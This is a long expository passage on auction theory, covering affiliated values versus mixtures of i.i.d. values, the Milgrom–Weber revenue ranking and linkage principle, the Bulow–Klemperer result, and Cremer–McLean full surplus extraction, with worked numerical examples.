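Economists and statisticians also use conditions that are weaker than affiliation but stronger than stochastic monotonicity, which requires only that some variables tend to be higher when the others are known to be higher. Fuchs and Wang (2026) propose one in *An MTP2 property for conditional distributions*. It applies the MTP2 inequality to the product of a density for some variables and a cumulative distribution function for the rest.

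Unlike affiliation, stochastic monotonicity can fail when a variable is dropped. In Fuchs and Wang's example, three variables each equal 0 or 1. If either of the first two changes from 0 to 1 while the other stays fixed, the third becomes more likely to be 1. But the first two usually differ, and the second has the stronger effect on the third. So when only the first is known, the third has a 58% chance of being 1 if the first is 0 and a 40% chance if the first is 1.

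Affiliation is a strong restriction when nothing else links the variables. Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues (2015), in *Total Positivity in Markov Structures*, drew 100,000 random correlation matrices for normally distributed variables. With three variables, 5,004 of the matrices gave affiliated variables; with four, 90 did; and with five, none did. They counted variables as affiliated if no off-diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix was positive, which means that no two variables are negatively related once all the others are known.

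Real data can come much closer to affiliation than random matrices do. Fallat and colleagues found only one negative partial correlation out of ten, at −0.00001, in the marks of 88 students in five mathematics subjects. A single underlying factor, such as general mathematical ability, would produce this pattern if it raised the marks in every subject. Exchangeable, normally distributed values are affiliated exactly when their correlation is non-negative, which is also the condition for them to be a mixture of i.i.d. values.

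### Where affiliated values and mixtures overlap

A common factor can make values both affiliated and a mixture of i.i.d. values. Suppose the market is in a state s with probability h(s), and that, given s, every bidder draws independently from a density g(v | s). The joint density of the state and all the values is

h(s) g(v₁ | s) g(v₂ | s) ⋯ g(vₙ | s).

Averaging over the state s gives a mixture by definition. For affiliation, Milgrom and Weber assume that whenever s′ > s, the ratio g(v | s′)/g(v | s) never falls as v rises. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property. It means that a higher value is never weaker evidence for the higher state, and it is equivalent to g satisfying the affiliation inequality in v and s. A product of non-negative functions that satisfy the inequality also satisfies it, so the state and the values are jointly affiliated. The values remain affiliated after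 averaging over the state.

Milgrom and Weber used this argument for drilling rights, where s is the unknown worth of the tract and each bidder has his own estimate of it. The argument also works for private values. In the earlier example, the market is either strong, with values uniform between 0.4 and 1, or weak, with values uniform between 0 and 0.6. The ratio of the strong density to the weak one is 0 for values below 0.4, 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and infinite above 0.6. The ratio never falls as the value rises, so the values are affiliated.

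In a smoother example, the two states have densities 1/2 + v and 3/2 − v and are equally likely. Averaging the products gives two bidders the joint density

f(v₁, v₂) = 1 + (2v₁ − 1)(2v₂ − 1)/4.

Each value taken alone is uniform, and the correlation is 1/12. The mixed derivative of ln f is 1/f², which is positive, as affiliation requires. Changing the plus sign in the joint density to a minus sign would leave the values exchangeable and uniform but make their correlation −1/12, so they would be neither affiliated nor a mixture of i.i.d. values.

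### Neither class contains the other

Anunrojwong and colleagues state as a lemma that some mixtures are not affiliated and some exchangeable, affiliated distributions are not mixtures. A mixture can fail to be affiliated when its states do not have ordered likelihood ratios.

In the earlier market, where every value is 0.5 in a calm state and 0 or 1 in a volatile one, the values are dependent but have zero covariance. Fallat and colleagues cite a theorem that associated values with zero covariance must be independent, so these values cannot be associated, let alone affiliated. They are not even positively quadrant dependent. A mixture always satisfies the quadrant inequality when the thresholds s and t are equal, but may violate it when they differ.

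Anunrojwong and colleagues give an example in which the covariance is positive and every combination of values can occur. There are three possible values, here 0, 1/2 and 1. With equal chance, both bidders draw from the probabilities (3/4, 1/8, 1/8) or both draw from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The joint probabilities, multiplied by 128, are:

| | Bidder 2: 0 | Bidder 2: 1/2 | Bidder 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
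| **Bidder 1: 0** | 40 | 14 | 10 |
| **Bidder 1: 1/2** | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| **Bidder 1: 1** | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Affiliation fails for the lists (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), because 10 × 17 = 170 exceeds 14 × 9 = 126. The likelihood ratio of the second state to the first is 1/3 at a value of 0, 4 at 1/2 and 2 at 1, so a value of 1/2 is stronger evidence for the second state than a value of 1. As a result, bidder 2's expected value is 0.27 when bidder 1's value is 0, 0.44 when it is 1/2 and 0.40 when it is 1. Under affiliation, bidder 2's expected value could never fall as bidder 1's value rose.

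For the reverse direction, the fifth version of the preprint by Anunrojwong and colleagues gives a distribution that is not in fact affiliated. With pᵢⱼ the probability that bidder 1 has the i-th lowest value and bidder 2 the j-th lowest, their numbers, multiplied by 503, are

p₁₁ = 112, p₁₂ = 64, p₁₃ = 32, p₂₂ = 38, p₂₃ = 64, p₃₃ = 33.

Their list of conditions for affiliation leaves out p₂₂p₃₃ ≥ p₂₃². The numbers violate this condition, since 38 × 33 = 1,254 is less than 64² = 4,096.

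To show that the distribution is not a mixture, Anunrojwong and colleagues check that both bidders have the top value less often than they would if their values were independent. But affiliated values are associated, so both bidders have the top value at least as often as they would under independence. No affiliated distribution can pass this check, so changing the numbers would not fix the argument.

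A different matrix proves that the lemma is correct:

| | Bidder 2: 0 | Bidder 2: 1/2 | Bidder 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1: 0** | 5/33 | 4/33 | 1/33 |
| **Bidder 1: 1/2** | 4/33 | 5/33 | 4/33 |
| **Bidder 1: 1** | 1/33 | 4/33 | 5/33 |

Two bidders' values are affiliated exactly when every 2×2 determinant, formed from any two rows and any two columns, is non-negative. Without the factor of 1/33, the nine determinants are 9, 16, 11, 16, 24, 16, 11, 16 and 9, so the values are affiliated. The full 3×3 determinant is 5 × 9 − 4 × 16 + 1 × 11 = −8, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. A mixture of i.i.d. values would have a positive semidefinite matrix, so these values are not such a mixture.

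If a value of 0 or 1 scores 2 and a value of 1/2 scores −3, the product of the two bidders' scores averages −1/11. This average is never negative in a mixture of i.i.d. values, so this also shows that the distribution is not a mixture.

Total positivity of order 3, which also requires the 3×3 determinant to be non-negative, would have excluded this matrix. With three possible values, a symmetric matrix of probabilities that meets this stronger condition is always a mixture, because it is positive semidefinite, and that is sufficient when there are at most four values.

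### Two possible values

Neither counterexample would work with only two possible values. In that case every mixture is affiliated, for any number of bidders. Let p be the probability of a high value in a given state. A particular list with k high values then has probability uₖ = E[pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ], where the average is over states. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (E[XY])² ≤ E[X²]E[Y²]. Choosing

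X² = pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ and Y² = pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

makes XY equal to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so uₖ² ≤ uₖ₋₁uₖ₊₁. This is the condition for affiliation when every uₖ is positive. If some uₖ is zero, p must be 0 or 1 in every state. All bidders then have the same value, and the values are affiliated in that case too. The underlying reason is that two states with two possible values always have ordered likelihood ratios, since the state with the larger p is the higher one.

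With two bidders, the converse also holds, and every exchangeable, affiliated distribution on two values is a mixture. Let m be each bidder's probability of a high value, and let ρ be the correlation, which affiliation makes non-negative. Suppose the bidders share a single draw with probability ρ and draw independently otherwise. Both values are then high with probability ρm + (1 − ρ)m², as a correlation of ρ requires. Once m is fixed, this probability determines the whole distribution. A shared draw is equivalent to a state in which p, the probability of a high value, is 0 or 1, so the construction is a mixture.

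Three bidders need three states, assuming u₁ and u₂ are positive:

| Probability of a high value in the state | Probability of the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | u₀ − u₁²/u₂ |
| u₂/(u₁ + u₂) | (u₁ + u₂)³/(u₁u₂) |
| 1 | u₃ − u₂²/u₁ |

The middle state accounts for all of u₁ and u₂, because the other two states never give a list with both high and low values. It also contributes u₁²/u₂ to u₀ and u₂²/u₁ to u₃, and the outer states supply the rest. The outer states' probabilities are non-negative because u₁² ≤ u₀u₂ and u₂² ≤ u₁u₃. For example, if u₀ = 0.4, u₁ = u₂ = 0.05 and u₃ = 0.3, the three states have probabilities 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25, and p is 1/2 in the middle one. If u₁ or u₂ is zero, both are zero by the inequalities, and the three values are always equal.

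The argument does not extend beyond three bidders, as *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* proves in general. With four bidders, for example, let u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ be 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4, each divided by 30. Every affiliation inequality holds, with u₁² = u₀u₂. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this equality in a mixture would require p/(1 − p) to be 1/2 in every state except one where all values are high. Then u₃ would be half of u₂, but here it is twice u₂.

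The result for two values also connects affiliated values and mixtures when there are many possible values. If we record only whether each bidder's value exceeds a price p, any mixture becomes a mixture on two values, which must be affiliated. So the pattern of who would pay more than p is affiliated at every price, whether the seller assumes affiliation or a mixture.

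## Auctions with affiliated values and a known distribution, 1982 to 1999

Milgrom and Weber brought affiliation into auction theory to find out which of the common auction formats earns a seller the most. They assumed that the seller and all the bidders know the joint distribution, so their theory has no worst-case distribution. They compared the second-price, first-price, English and Dutch auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays his own bid. In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder remains, and in a Dutch auction it falls until somebody claims the object. The Dutch auction needs no separate analysis because each bidder in effect chooses the price at which he will claim the object, and the bidder with the highest price wins and pays it, as in a first-price auction.

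### Revenue equivalence

When two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/3 on average. In a first-price auction, if the rival bids half his value, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability 2b. His expected gain, 2b(v − b), is largest at b = v/2. So in equilibrium each bidder bids half his value, and the seller collects half the higher value, which also averages 1/3.

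The two formats earn the same for any number of bidders and any common distribution, as long as the values are independent. To see why, fix the rivals' behaviour. Each possible bid then gives a bidder some probability p of winning at some expected payment e(p). A bidder with value v maximises vp − e(p), so e′(p) = v at his best choice. If p(t) is the winning probability that a bidder with value t chooses, and the bidder with the lowest value pays nothing, a bidder with value v must pay

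∫₀ᵛ t p′(t) dt

on average. In all four formats the highest value wins, so p(t) is the same function and the payments are the same. With two uniform bidders p(t) = t, and the payment is v²/2.

This argument requires independent values because every bidder must face the same pairs of p and e(p), whatever his value. When values are affiliated, a bidder with a high value expects stronger rivals than a bidder with a low value does. The same bid therefore wins less often for him, and in a second-price auction he pays more on average when it wins.

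### Signals and values

Revenue equivalence also assumes that bidders know what the object is worth to them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), Robert Wilson's papers of 1969 and 1977 dealt with the case where the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Drilling rights are the usual example, and Milgrom and Weber call this the mineral-rights model. The tract has an unknown value V, and given V, the bidders' estimates are independent draws from a distribution that depends on V. As in the earlier market with hidden states, the estimates are a mixture of i.i.d. values. They are also affiliated if the distribution has the monotone likelihood ratio property.

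Their general symmetric model covers this case, private values and the cases in between. Bidder i observes a signal Xᵢ, a number that summarizes what he knows about the object and his rivals' signals. Other variables, such as an expert's appraisal or the tastes of future buyers, may also affect the object's value. Bidder i's value Vᵢ is a function of his own signal, the other signals and these variables. The function is the same for every bidder, never falls when an argument rises, and does not depend on which rival holds which signal. The signals and other variables are affiliated, and their joint distribution is symmetric in the signals. Private values are the special case Vᵢ = Xᵢ, and the mineral-rights model is the special case Vᵢ = V for every bidder.

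Bidding depends on one function of two signals. Let Y₁ be the highest rival signal, and let

w(x, y) = E[V₁ | X₁ = x, Y₁ = y]

be what the object is worth on average to a bidder with signal x whose strongest rival has signal y. By the result on conditional expectations, w never falls when x or y rises.

### Bids in the two sealed-bid formats

In a second-price auction, a bidder with signal x bids w(x, x), the object's expected value to him if his strongest rival has the same signal. If all his rivals follow this rule, beating a strongest rival with signal y gains him w(x, y) − w(y, y) on average. This gain is positive when y is below x and negative when y is above it. A bid of w(x, x) wins in the first case and loses in the second, so he cannot do better.

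In a first-price auction the bidder must also decide how far to shade his bid. Let Q(x | x) be the probability that all his rivals have signals below his own, and q(x | x) the density of the strongest rival's signal at x. If he bids like someone with a slightly higher signal, he beats a few more rivals, each worth w(x, x) − b(x), but pays more whenever he would have won anyway. These effects balance when

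b′(x) = [w(x, x) − b(x)] q(x | x) / Q(x | x).

In an example from Vijay Krishna's textbook, also used in the lecture notes *Auctions 3*, two bidders have signals X₁ = S₁ + T and X₂ = S₂ + T, where S₁, S₂ and T are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both bidders value the object at the average of the two signals. Given T, the signals are independent draws from the uniform distribution between T and T + 1, so they are a mixture of i.i.d. values. A higher T shifts this range upwards, which satisfies the likelihood-ratio condition, so the signals are also affiliated. Their correlation is 1/2.

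Here w(x, y) = (x + y)/2, so each bidder in the second-price auction bids his signal. The seller collects the lower signal, which averages 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

In the first-price auction, the rival's signal is below the bidder's signal x when S₂ is below S₁. Given S₁, this has probability S₁. Given only the sum x, S₁ averages x/2 because S₁ and T are interchangeable, so Q(x | x) = x/2. The density q(x | x) is 1, so the equation for the bid becomes b′(x) = [x − b(x)] × 2/x, with solution b(x) = 2x/3. The higher signal averages 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, so the seller's expected revenue is 2/3 × 7/6 = 7/9, which is 1/18 less than in the second-price auction.

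A bidder with a signal of 1 expects the object to be worth 1. If he wins, he learns that the other signal was lower. That signal then averages 2/3, so the object is worth only 5/6 on average. This drop is the winner's curse, which three petroleum engineers blamed for the oil companies' poor profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. Bidders who understand it do not lose money on average. This bidder bids 2/3 in the first-price auction, and in the second-price auction he bids 1 but pays 2/3 on average when he wins. Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory*, shows that in both formats the expected price is below the object's expected value given winning.

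In the mineral-rights model, a bidder's profit depends more on how private his information is than on how accurate it is. Milgrom and Weber describe a first-price auction in which two bidders share the same good estimate and a third has a less accurate estimate that only he knows. The two better-informed bidders compete away all their profit, but the third may still earn some.

### The linkage principle

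The 1/18 comes from a general property of auctions with affiliated signals in which the highest signal wins and only the winner pays. Let M(z, x) be the expected payment, given that he wins, of a bidder who has signal x but bids as if it were z. M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which M rises with z and x respectively. M₂ measures how much the price depends on the winner's signal other than through his own bid. If formats A and B both charge nothing to a winner with the lowest signal, here 0, and M₂ is at least as high in A as in B wherever z = x, then A earns at least as much as B.

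The proof starts from the bidder's choice of z. His expected gain is

∫₀ᶻ w(x, y) q(y | x) dy − M(z, x) Q(z | x),

where Q(z | x) is the probability that every rival signal is below z, given that his own is x. In equilibrium z = x must be his best choice, so the derivative with respect to z is zero there:

w(x, x) q(x | x) = M₁(x, x) Q(x | x) + M(x, x) q(x | x).

Solving for M₁ gives

M₁(x, x) = [w(x, x) − M(x, x)] q(x | x) / Q(x | x).

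The joint distribution alone determines the functions w, q and Q, so they are the same in both formats.

Now let D(x) be the payment M(x, x) in A minus the payment in B. As x rises, each payment rises at the rate M₁ + M₂. Subtracting one format from the other gives

D′(x) = −D(x) q(x | x) / Q(x | x) + [M₂ in A − M₂ in B].

The term in brackets is never negative. If D(x) is negative, the first term is positive or zero, so D cannot be falling. Since D starts at 0 and could become negative only by falling while it was negative, D(x) is never negative. A winner with any given signal therefore pays at least as much in A as in B.

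In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so M₂ = 0. In a second-price auction he pays w(Y₁, Y₁), and

M(z, x) = E[w(Y₁, Y₁) | X₁ = x, Y₁ < z].

Under affiliation, this expectation never falls as x rises, so M₂ ≥ 0. The second-price auction therefore earns at least as much as the first-price auction.

In the example, winners with a signal x below 1 pay 2x/3 on average in both formats, because once such a bidder knows that the rival's signal is below some z no higher than his own, his own signal gives no further information about the rival's. A signal x above 1 does give further information, because T, and therefore the rival's signal, must be at least x − 1. Winners with these signals pay (x − 1)/(3x) more on average in the second-price auction, which for x = 1.5 means about 1.11 instead of 1. Averaged over all winners, the difference is 1/18.

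The proof needs affiliation to establish the sign of M₂. With a mixture of i.i.d. signals that is not affiliated, M₂ may not have that sign. In the earlier mixture with three possible values, one bidder's expected value could fall as the other's rose, and the proof gives no ranking for such signals. The result also does not cover auctions in which losers pay, for which Krishna gives a separate version.

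The revenue ranking depends just as much on symmetry between bidders. Suppose one bidder's value is always 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 1/2, independently. Independent values are affiliated, but here the first-price auction raises more revenue. The strong bidder bids 1/2, the least that is sure to win, whereas in a second-price auction he pays the weak bidder's value, which averages 1/4. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, proved that a first-price auction with asymmetric bidders and affiliated signals still has an equilibrium in which higher signals lead to higher bids.

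Risk aversion also works against the ranking, because it leads first-price bidders to bid more to reduce their risk of losing, but with private values it leaves second-price bids unchanged. Milgrom and Weber conclude that when bidders are risk averse and their signals are affiliated, either format may bring in more revenue.

### Publishing information and the English auction

A seller who has an appraisal of the object can link the price to the appraisal by publishing it. If the seller in the example knows T and announces it, the signals are then independent and a first-price bidder bids T + Sᵢ/2. The seller's revenue from the first-price auction rises from 7/9 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. Revenue from the second-price auction is 5/6 with or without the announcement, because a bidder who imagines a tie at x values the object at x whatever T is.

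In general, publishing the appraisal can also raise revenue in a second-price auction. Let X₀ be the appraisal, affiliated with everything else, and let x and y be the two highest signals, with x above y. Without an announcement, the price is w(y, y), which the runner-up computes by averaging over X₀ as if the top two signals were both y. But the winner's signal is higher than y, so under affiliation X₀ is on average at least as favourable as the runner-up assumed. If the runner-up sees X₀ before bidding, his bid is therefore on average at least as high as w(y, y).

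Milgrom and Weber show that, in each of the formats, always reporting the appraisal earns the seller at least as much on average as censoring, summarising or blurring it. Publishing only good news does not help her, because bidders who know her policy treat silence as bad news.

An English auction reveals bidders' information even if the seller discloses nothing. In Milgrom and Weber's version, each bidder can see the price and how many rivals remain. While everyone is still in, a bidder stays until the price reaches what the object would be worth if all the signals equalled his own. When somebody drops out, the others infer his signal from the price at which he left and revise their limits. The last two bidders therefore know all the other signals, and the rest of the auction is equivalent to a second-price auction between them. The losers' signals play the role of X₀ in the argument above,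 so the English auction's expected revenue is at least as high as the second-price auction's. With only two bidders, nobody drops out before this final stage, so the two formats are equivalent.

Adding a third bidder to the example shows the size of the effect. The third bidder's signal is X₃ = S₃ + T, and the object is worth the average of the three signals. In the English auction the price is (2 × the second-highest signal + the lowest signal)/3, which averages (2 × 1 + 3/4)/3 = 11/12, or about 0.917. In the second-price auction the runner-up has to estimate the lowest signal, and he does so as if he were tied with the winner. His estimate averages 0.702, while the lowest signal averages 0.75, so revenue averages about 0.901.

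English auctions yield the highest expected revenue, followed by second-price auctions, then first-price and Dutch auctions, but all four yield the same when signals are independent. Milgrom and Weber think this ranking may explain why, by one estimate, at least three-quarters of the world's auctions use ascending bids.

Reserve prices do not change the revenue ranking of the auction formats, but they complicate the publication of information. If the seller publishes bad news and keeps the reserve fixed, some bidders stay away, so she must adjust the reserve to keep them. In the model, the seller also earns at least as much if she lowers the reserve and raises the entry fee so that the same bidders take part. A winner pays the reserve when no rival is strong enough to take part, which happens more often to winners with low signals. The reserve therefore weakens the positive link between the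 winner's signal and the price, while a fee does not.

*Ascending Auctions with Multidimensional Signals* (Heumann, 2016) shows that the advice to publish information can fail when each bidder observes several normally distributed signals instead of one. Even with symmetric bidders, a precise enough public signal can push the seller's profit arbitrarily close to 0.

Perry and Reny (1999), in *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions*, gave a counterexample to the principle with two bidders and two identical units. They used the multi-unit Vickrey auction, in which a bidder who wins k units pays the k highest losing bids of his rivals. The proof of the principle for one object relies on two tied bidders having the same signal, whatever the seller publishes. With two units, one bidder's bid for a second unit competes with the other's bid for a first, so the contest is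 asymmetric even though the bidders are symmetric. These bids can tie when the signals differ, and the signals at which they tie may change with the seller's announcement.

### Private values

If bidders know their own values, then w(x, x) = x. A bidder in an English auction stays until the price reaches his value, and the English and second-price auctions both earn the second-highest value. Publishing the seller's information doesn't raise revenue in either auction, because bidders learn nothing new about their own values. When values are affiliated, the first-price auction still earns no more on average than the other two, but it can gain from publication because its bids depend on how strong bidders expect their rivals to be.

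If each signal in the example were the bidder's own value, w(x, x) would still be x, so the bids would be the same and revenue would again be 5/6 and 7/9. Only the bidders' profits would change, because the winner's value would be the higher signal instead of the average. Dividing everything by 2 to put values between 0 and 1 gives revenues of 5/12 and 7/18.

Affiliation can also change how competition affects first-price bids. Krishna reports a finding by Pinkse and Tan (2005) that when values are independent given some common factor, such as the strength of the market, an extra bidder may lead someone with a given value to bid less. Beating many rivals is stronger evidence of a weak market than beating few, and a lower bid is enough to win in a weak market.

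*Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models* describes how economists could read the ranking as a statement about relaxing independence, with the advantage of the English and second-price auctions growing as signals become more positively dependent. This advantage depends on what bidders know and how they behave. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris find that the first-price auction has the best revenue guarantee of the formats they compare when they allow for every equilibrium or for more general information.

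### One more bidder

The seller's choice of format may matter less than the number of bidders. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, start with one buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The seller's best option is to ask for 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. With a second such buyer, independent of the first, an auction with no reserve earns 1/3 on average. They prove more generally that an auction with N + 1 bidders and no reserve beats the best possible mechanism with N.

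Their proof borrows marginal revenue from the theory of monopoly. For a value v with distribution F and density f, marginal revenue is

MR(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

or 2v − 1 in the uniform case. Among all values above a price p, marginal revenue averages exactly p. So whatever price the runner-up sets, it equals the winner's average marginal revenue, and the expected revenue of the auction is the expected marginal revenue of the winner. Bulow and Klemperer assume that MR rises with v, so that the highest bidder also has the highest marginal revenue.

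With N bidders and the best reserve, the seller's expected revenue is the expected maximum of the marginal revenues MR₁, …, MR_N and 0. With N + 1 bidders and no reserve, the extra bidder's MR replaces the 0. The average of that MR is his lowest possible value, which is at least 0 if he is a serious bidder, meaning he values the object at least as much as the seller does. Replacing the 0 with an independent random number whose average is at least 0 cannot lower the expected maximum. For example, if bidders' values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the seller earns 5/12 on average with two bidders and the best reserve, and 1/2 with three bidders and no reserve.

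The result depends on the bidders being serious. In the example with one buyer, if the second bidder is serious with a probability below 3/4, the seller does better with one bidder and a price of 1/2.

Dependent values complicate the proof, because if the first N bidders have low marginal revenues, the extra bidder probably does too. Bulow and Klemperer therefore compute each bidder's marginal revenue from his distribution given everyone else's signals. Given those signals, the extra bidder's marginal revenue still averages his lowest possible value. The result then holds for private values, affiliated or not, provided marginal revenue still rises with the bidder's signal, and for any values if the signals are affiliated. It compares the auction that includes the extra bidder with an English auction among N bidders in which the seller makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer to the last one,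 after seeing where the others dropped out.

With private values, a second bidder is more useful to the seller when the two values are positively dependent. If the marginal distributions are fixed, affiliation narrows the average gap between the values without changing their mean, so the lower value is higher on average. For two values uniform on [0, 1], an auction with no reserve earns 1/3 on average if the values are independent and 1/2 if they are always equal. If they always add up to 1, it earns 1/4, which the seller could also get from one bidder.

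When signals are independent and bidders are risk-neutral, the English auction with a final offer is the best of all mechanisms for the seller. When signals are affiliated, Bulow and Klemperer report from work by Giuseppe Lopomo that it is the best only among mechanisms in which losers pay nothing, the winner must have the highest signal, and the winner's payment never falls when his own signal rises. Without those restrictions, the seller can generally take the bidders' entire surplus, and she then earns more from N bidders than from N + 1 in an auction without a reserve. In the example with two bidders and signals Sᵢ + T, the object is worth 1 on average, and the second-price auction, the better of the two sealed-bid formats, leaves the bidders 1/6.

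## Extracting the whole surplus from known correlation, 1981 to the 2010s

Standard auctions leave bidders some profit even when the seller knows the joint distribution of their values. If the values are correlated, she can often take that profit too, by making part of each bidder's payment a bet on what the others report. She sets the odds so that, on average, a bidder breaks even on the bet if he reports his value truthfully and loses money if he misreports it.

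### Myerson's side bet

Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) deals mainly with independent values but gives one correlated example near the end. Two bidders each value the object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. The whole surplus available is the higher value, which averages 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 100 = 70. A second-price auction without a reserve earns 40 on average. With a reserve of 100 it earns 2/3 × 100, or about 66.7, because the object goes unsold when both values are 10.

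Myerson's auction earns 70. It sells to the bidder with the higher report at a price equal to that report, and a coin flip breaks ties. A bidder who reports 10 must also take a side bet, in which he receives 15 if the other bidder also reports 10 and pays 30 if the other reports 100.

A bidder whose value is 10 thinks his rival's value is also 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0 to him. For a bidder whose value is 100, that probability is only 1/3, so if he reports 10, the bet costs him 2/3 × 30 − 1/3 × 15 = 15 on average. Lying lets him buy the object for 10 if his rival also reports 10 and he wins the coin flip. That chance is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 90 = 15, the same as the bet's average cost. Neither kind of bidder makes a profit on average, and neither gains by lying if he expects his rival to be honest.

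The seller can extract the whole surplus only if it can pay the bidders. Myerson shows that if payments can go only from the bidders to the seller, the seller can earn at most 66⅔, which the reserve of 100 achieves.

### When the bets exist

*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gave general sufficient conditions for the seller to take the whole surplus. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) characterised exactly when this is possible. Suppose each bidder has finitely many possible values, and let pᵢ be the list of probabilities that a bidder with the i-th value assigns to his rivals' possible values. A second-price auction leaves this bidder an average profit of πᵢ. The seller wants to add a fee that depends on the rivals' bids and averages πᵢ for a bidder with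 the i-th value, for every i.

She could use one fee schedule c, whatever the bidder bids, that satisfies pᵢ · c = πᵢ for every i. These linear equations have a solution for every possible list of profits exactly when the lists pᵢ are linearly independent. In Myerson's example, a bidder with value 100 makes 1/3 × 90 = 30 on average in the second-price auction, and a bidder with value 10 makes nothing. Solving the equations gives a schedule in which each bidder receives 30 if his rival bids 10 and pays 60 if his rival bids 100. The fees bring in 15 per bidder on average, which raises expected revenue from 40 to 70.

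A bidder's own bid does not affect his fee, so bidding his value is still his best choice whatever his rival does, and Cremer and McLean call this a dominant-strategy auction. It fails the stricter definition used in robust auction design, which also requires that a truthful bidder never lose money, because a bidder here loses 60 whenever his rival bids 100.

If honesty only has to be the best reply to honest rivals, the seller can offer a separate fee schedule for each report. A weaker condition then suffices, which Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) state in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*: no list pᵢ may be a weighted average of the lists at the bidder's other values. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, describe how to build the schedules. If pᵢ is not such an average, there is a bet xᵢ that is fair to a bidder with the i-th value but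 loses money on average for a bidder with any other value. The schedule meant for the i-th value charges πᵢ plus α times this bet. If α is large enough, bidders with other values avoid that schedule.

With two possible values, both conditions require only that the two lists differ, so any correlation is enough. If the correlation is negative, the seller reverses the bet and rewards reports that differ. The two conditions first differ with four possible values, when the lists can form the corners of a flat quadrilateral. The four lists are then linearly dependent, but none is a weighted average of the others.

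McAfee and Reny extended the result to a continuum of values. Exact extraction cannot be guaranteed there, but the seller can use a finite menu of fee schedules to leave every bidder with less surplus than any chosen positive amount, if a bidder's beliefs at one value are never an average of the beliefs at other values. They conclude that the profits bidders earn from private information are an artifact of assuming independence.

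Affiliation does not guarantee this condition. McAfee and Reny give an affiliated density that violates it because the density is linear in the bidder's own value. The density 1 + (2v₁ − 1)(2v₂ − 1)/4, which is both affiliated and a mixture of i.i.d. values, is also linear in each value. The expected fee under any schedule is therefore linear in the bidder's value v, and if the bidder chooses the cheapest schedule from a menu, the expected fee is concave in v. The bidder's expected profit in a second-price auction, π(v) = 5v²/8 − v³/3 + v⁴/6, is strictly convex, so the fee cannot equal the profit at every v. Because v is uniform, the average of a concave fee is at most the fee at v = 1/2. That fee cannot exceed π(1/2) = 1/8, or a bidder with that value would stay out. The profit averages 19/120, so each bidder keeps at least 19/120 − 1/8 = 1/30 on average.

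The seller can collect the full 1/8 by charging each bidder a fee of 5.5 times his rival's bid, minus 2.625. Revenue is then about 0.592, out of a surplus of 0.658. But a bidder whose value is at most 1 may have to pay a fee of up to 2.875.

### The jump at independence

Myerson's example shows what happens as the correlation shrinks. Let both values be 10, or both be 100, with probability 1/4 + δ each, and let each mixed case have probability 1/4 − δ. The correlation is 4δ, and Myerson's numbers correspond to δ = 1/12. Write g for what a bidder who reports 10 receives if the other report matches, and ℓ for what he pays if it does not. The bet is fair to an honest bidder if

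g(1/2 + 2δ) = ℓ(1/2 − 2δ).

It costs a bidder with value 100 as much as he gains by lying if

ℓ(1/2 + 2δ) − g(1/2 − 2δ) = 45(1/2 − 2δ).

Solving the two equations gives

g = 45(1/2 − 2δ)² / (4δ).

| δ | Received for a match (g) | Paid otherwise (ℓ) | Revenue with the bet | Revenue with a reserve of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 15 | 30 | 70 | 66.7 |
| 0.01 | 259 | 281 | 76.6 | 74 |
| 0.001 | 2,790 | 2,812 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
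| 0 | no bet works | no bet works | none | 75 |

As δ falls towards 0, revenue with the bet approaches 77.5, but at δ = 0 the best possible revenue is 75. The values are then independent, so a bidder with value 100 and a bidder with value 10 have the same beliefs about their rival. Any bet that is fair to one is therefore fair to the other, and does not deter either from misreporting their value.

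The jump can be much larger. If the 1/4 in the density above is replaced by a small positive number k, a second-price auction with the best fees earns close to 7/12. At k = 0 the values are independent and uniform, and no mechanism can earn more than 5/12. The bet needed is roughly 3/(2k) times the rival's bid, so the stakes again grow without limit as k approaches 0. The jump also affects a seller who measures regret against the second-best benchmark, the best revenue for the true distribution.

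### Risk, limited liability and collusion

The theory assumes that bidders care only about their average gain. A risk-averse bidder turns down a fair bet, so the seller has to add a premium. At δ = 0.001 the bet raises revenue by only about 2.5. If bidders required a premium of one-thousandth of the 2,790 at stake, it would cost the seller about 2.8 on average, and she would do better with the reserve of 100. Myerson expected optimal auctions for risk-averse bidders to be less extreme, and with even slight risk aversion the jump in this example disappears.

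Bidders may also be unable to pay. In Myerson's example, suppose nobody can pay more than 100 on a lost bet. The loss ℓ equals 45(1/4 − 4δ²)/(4δ), so the bet works only if δ is at least 1/36, which means a correlation of at least 1/9.

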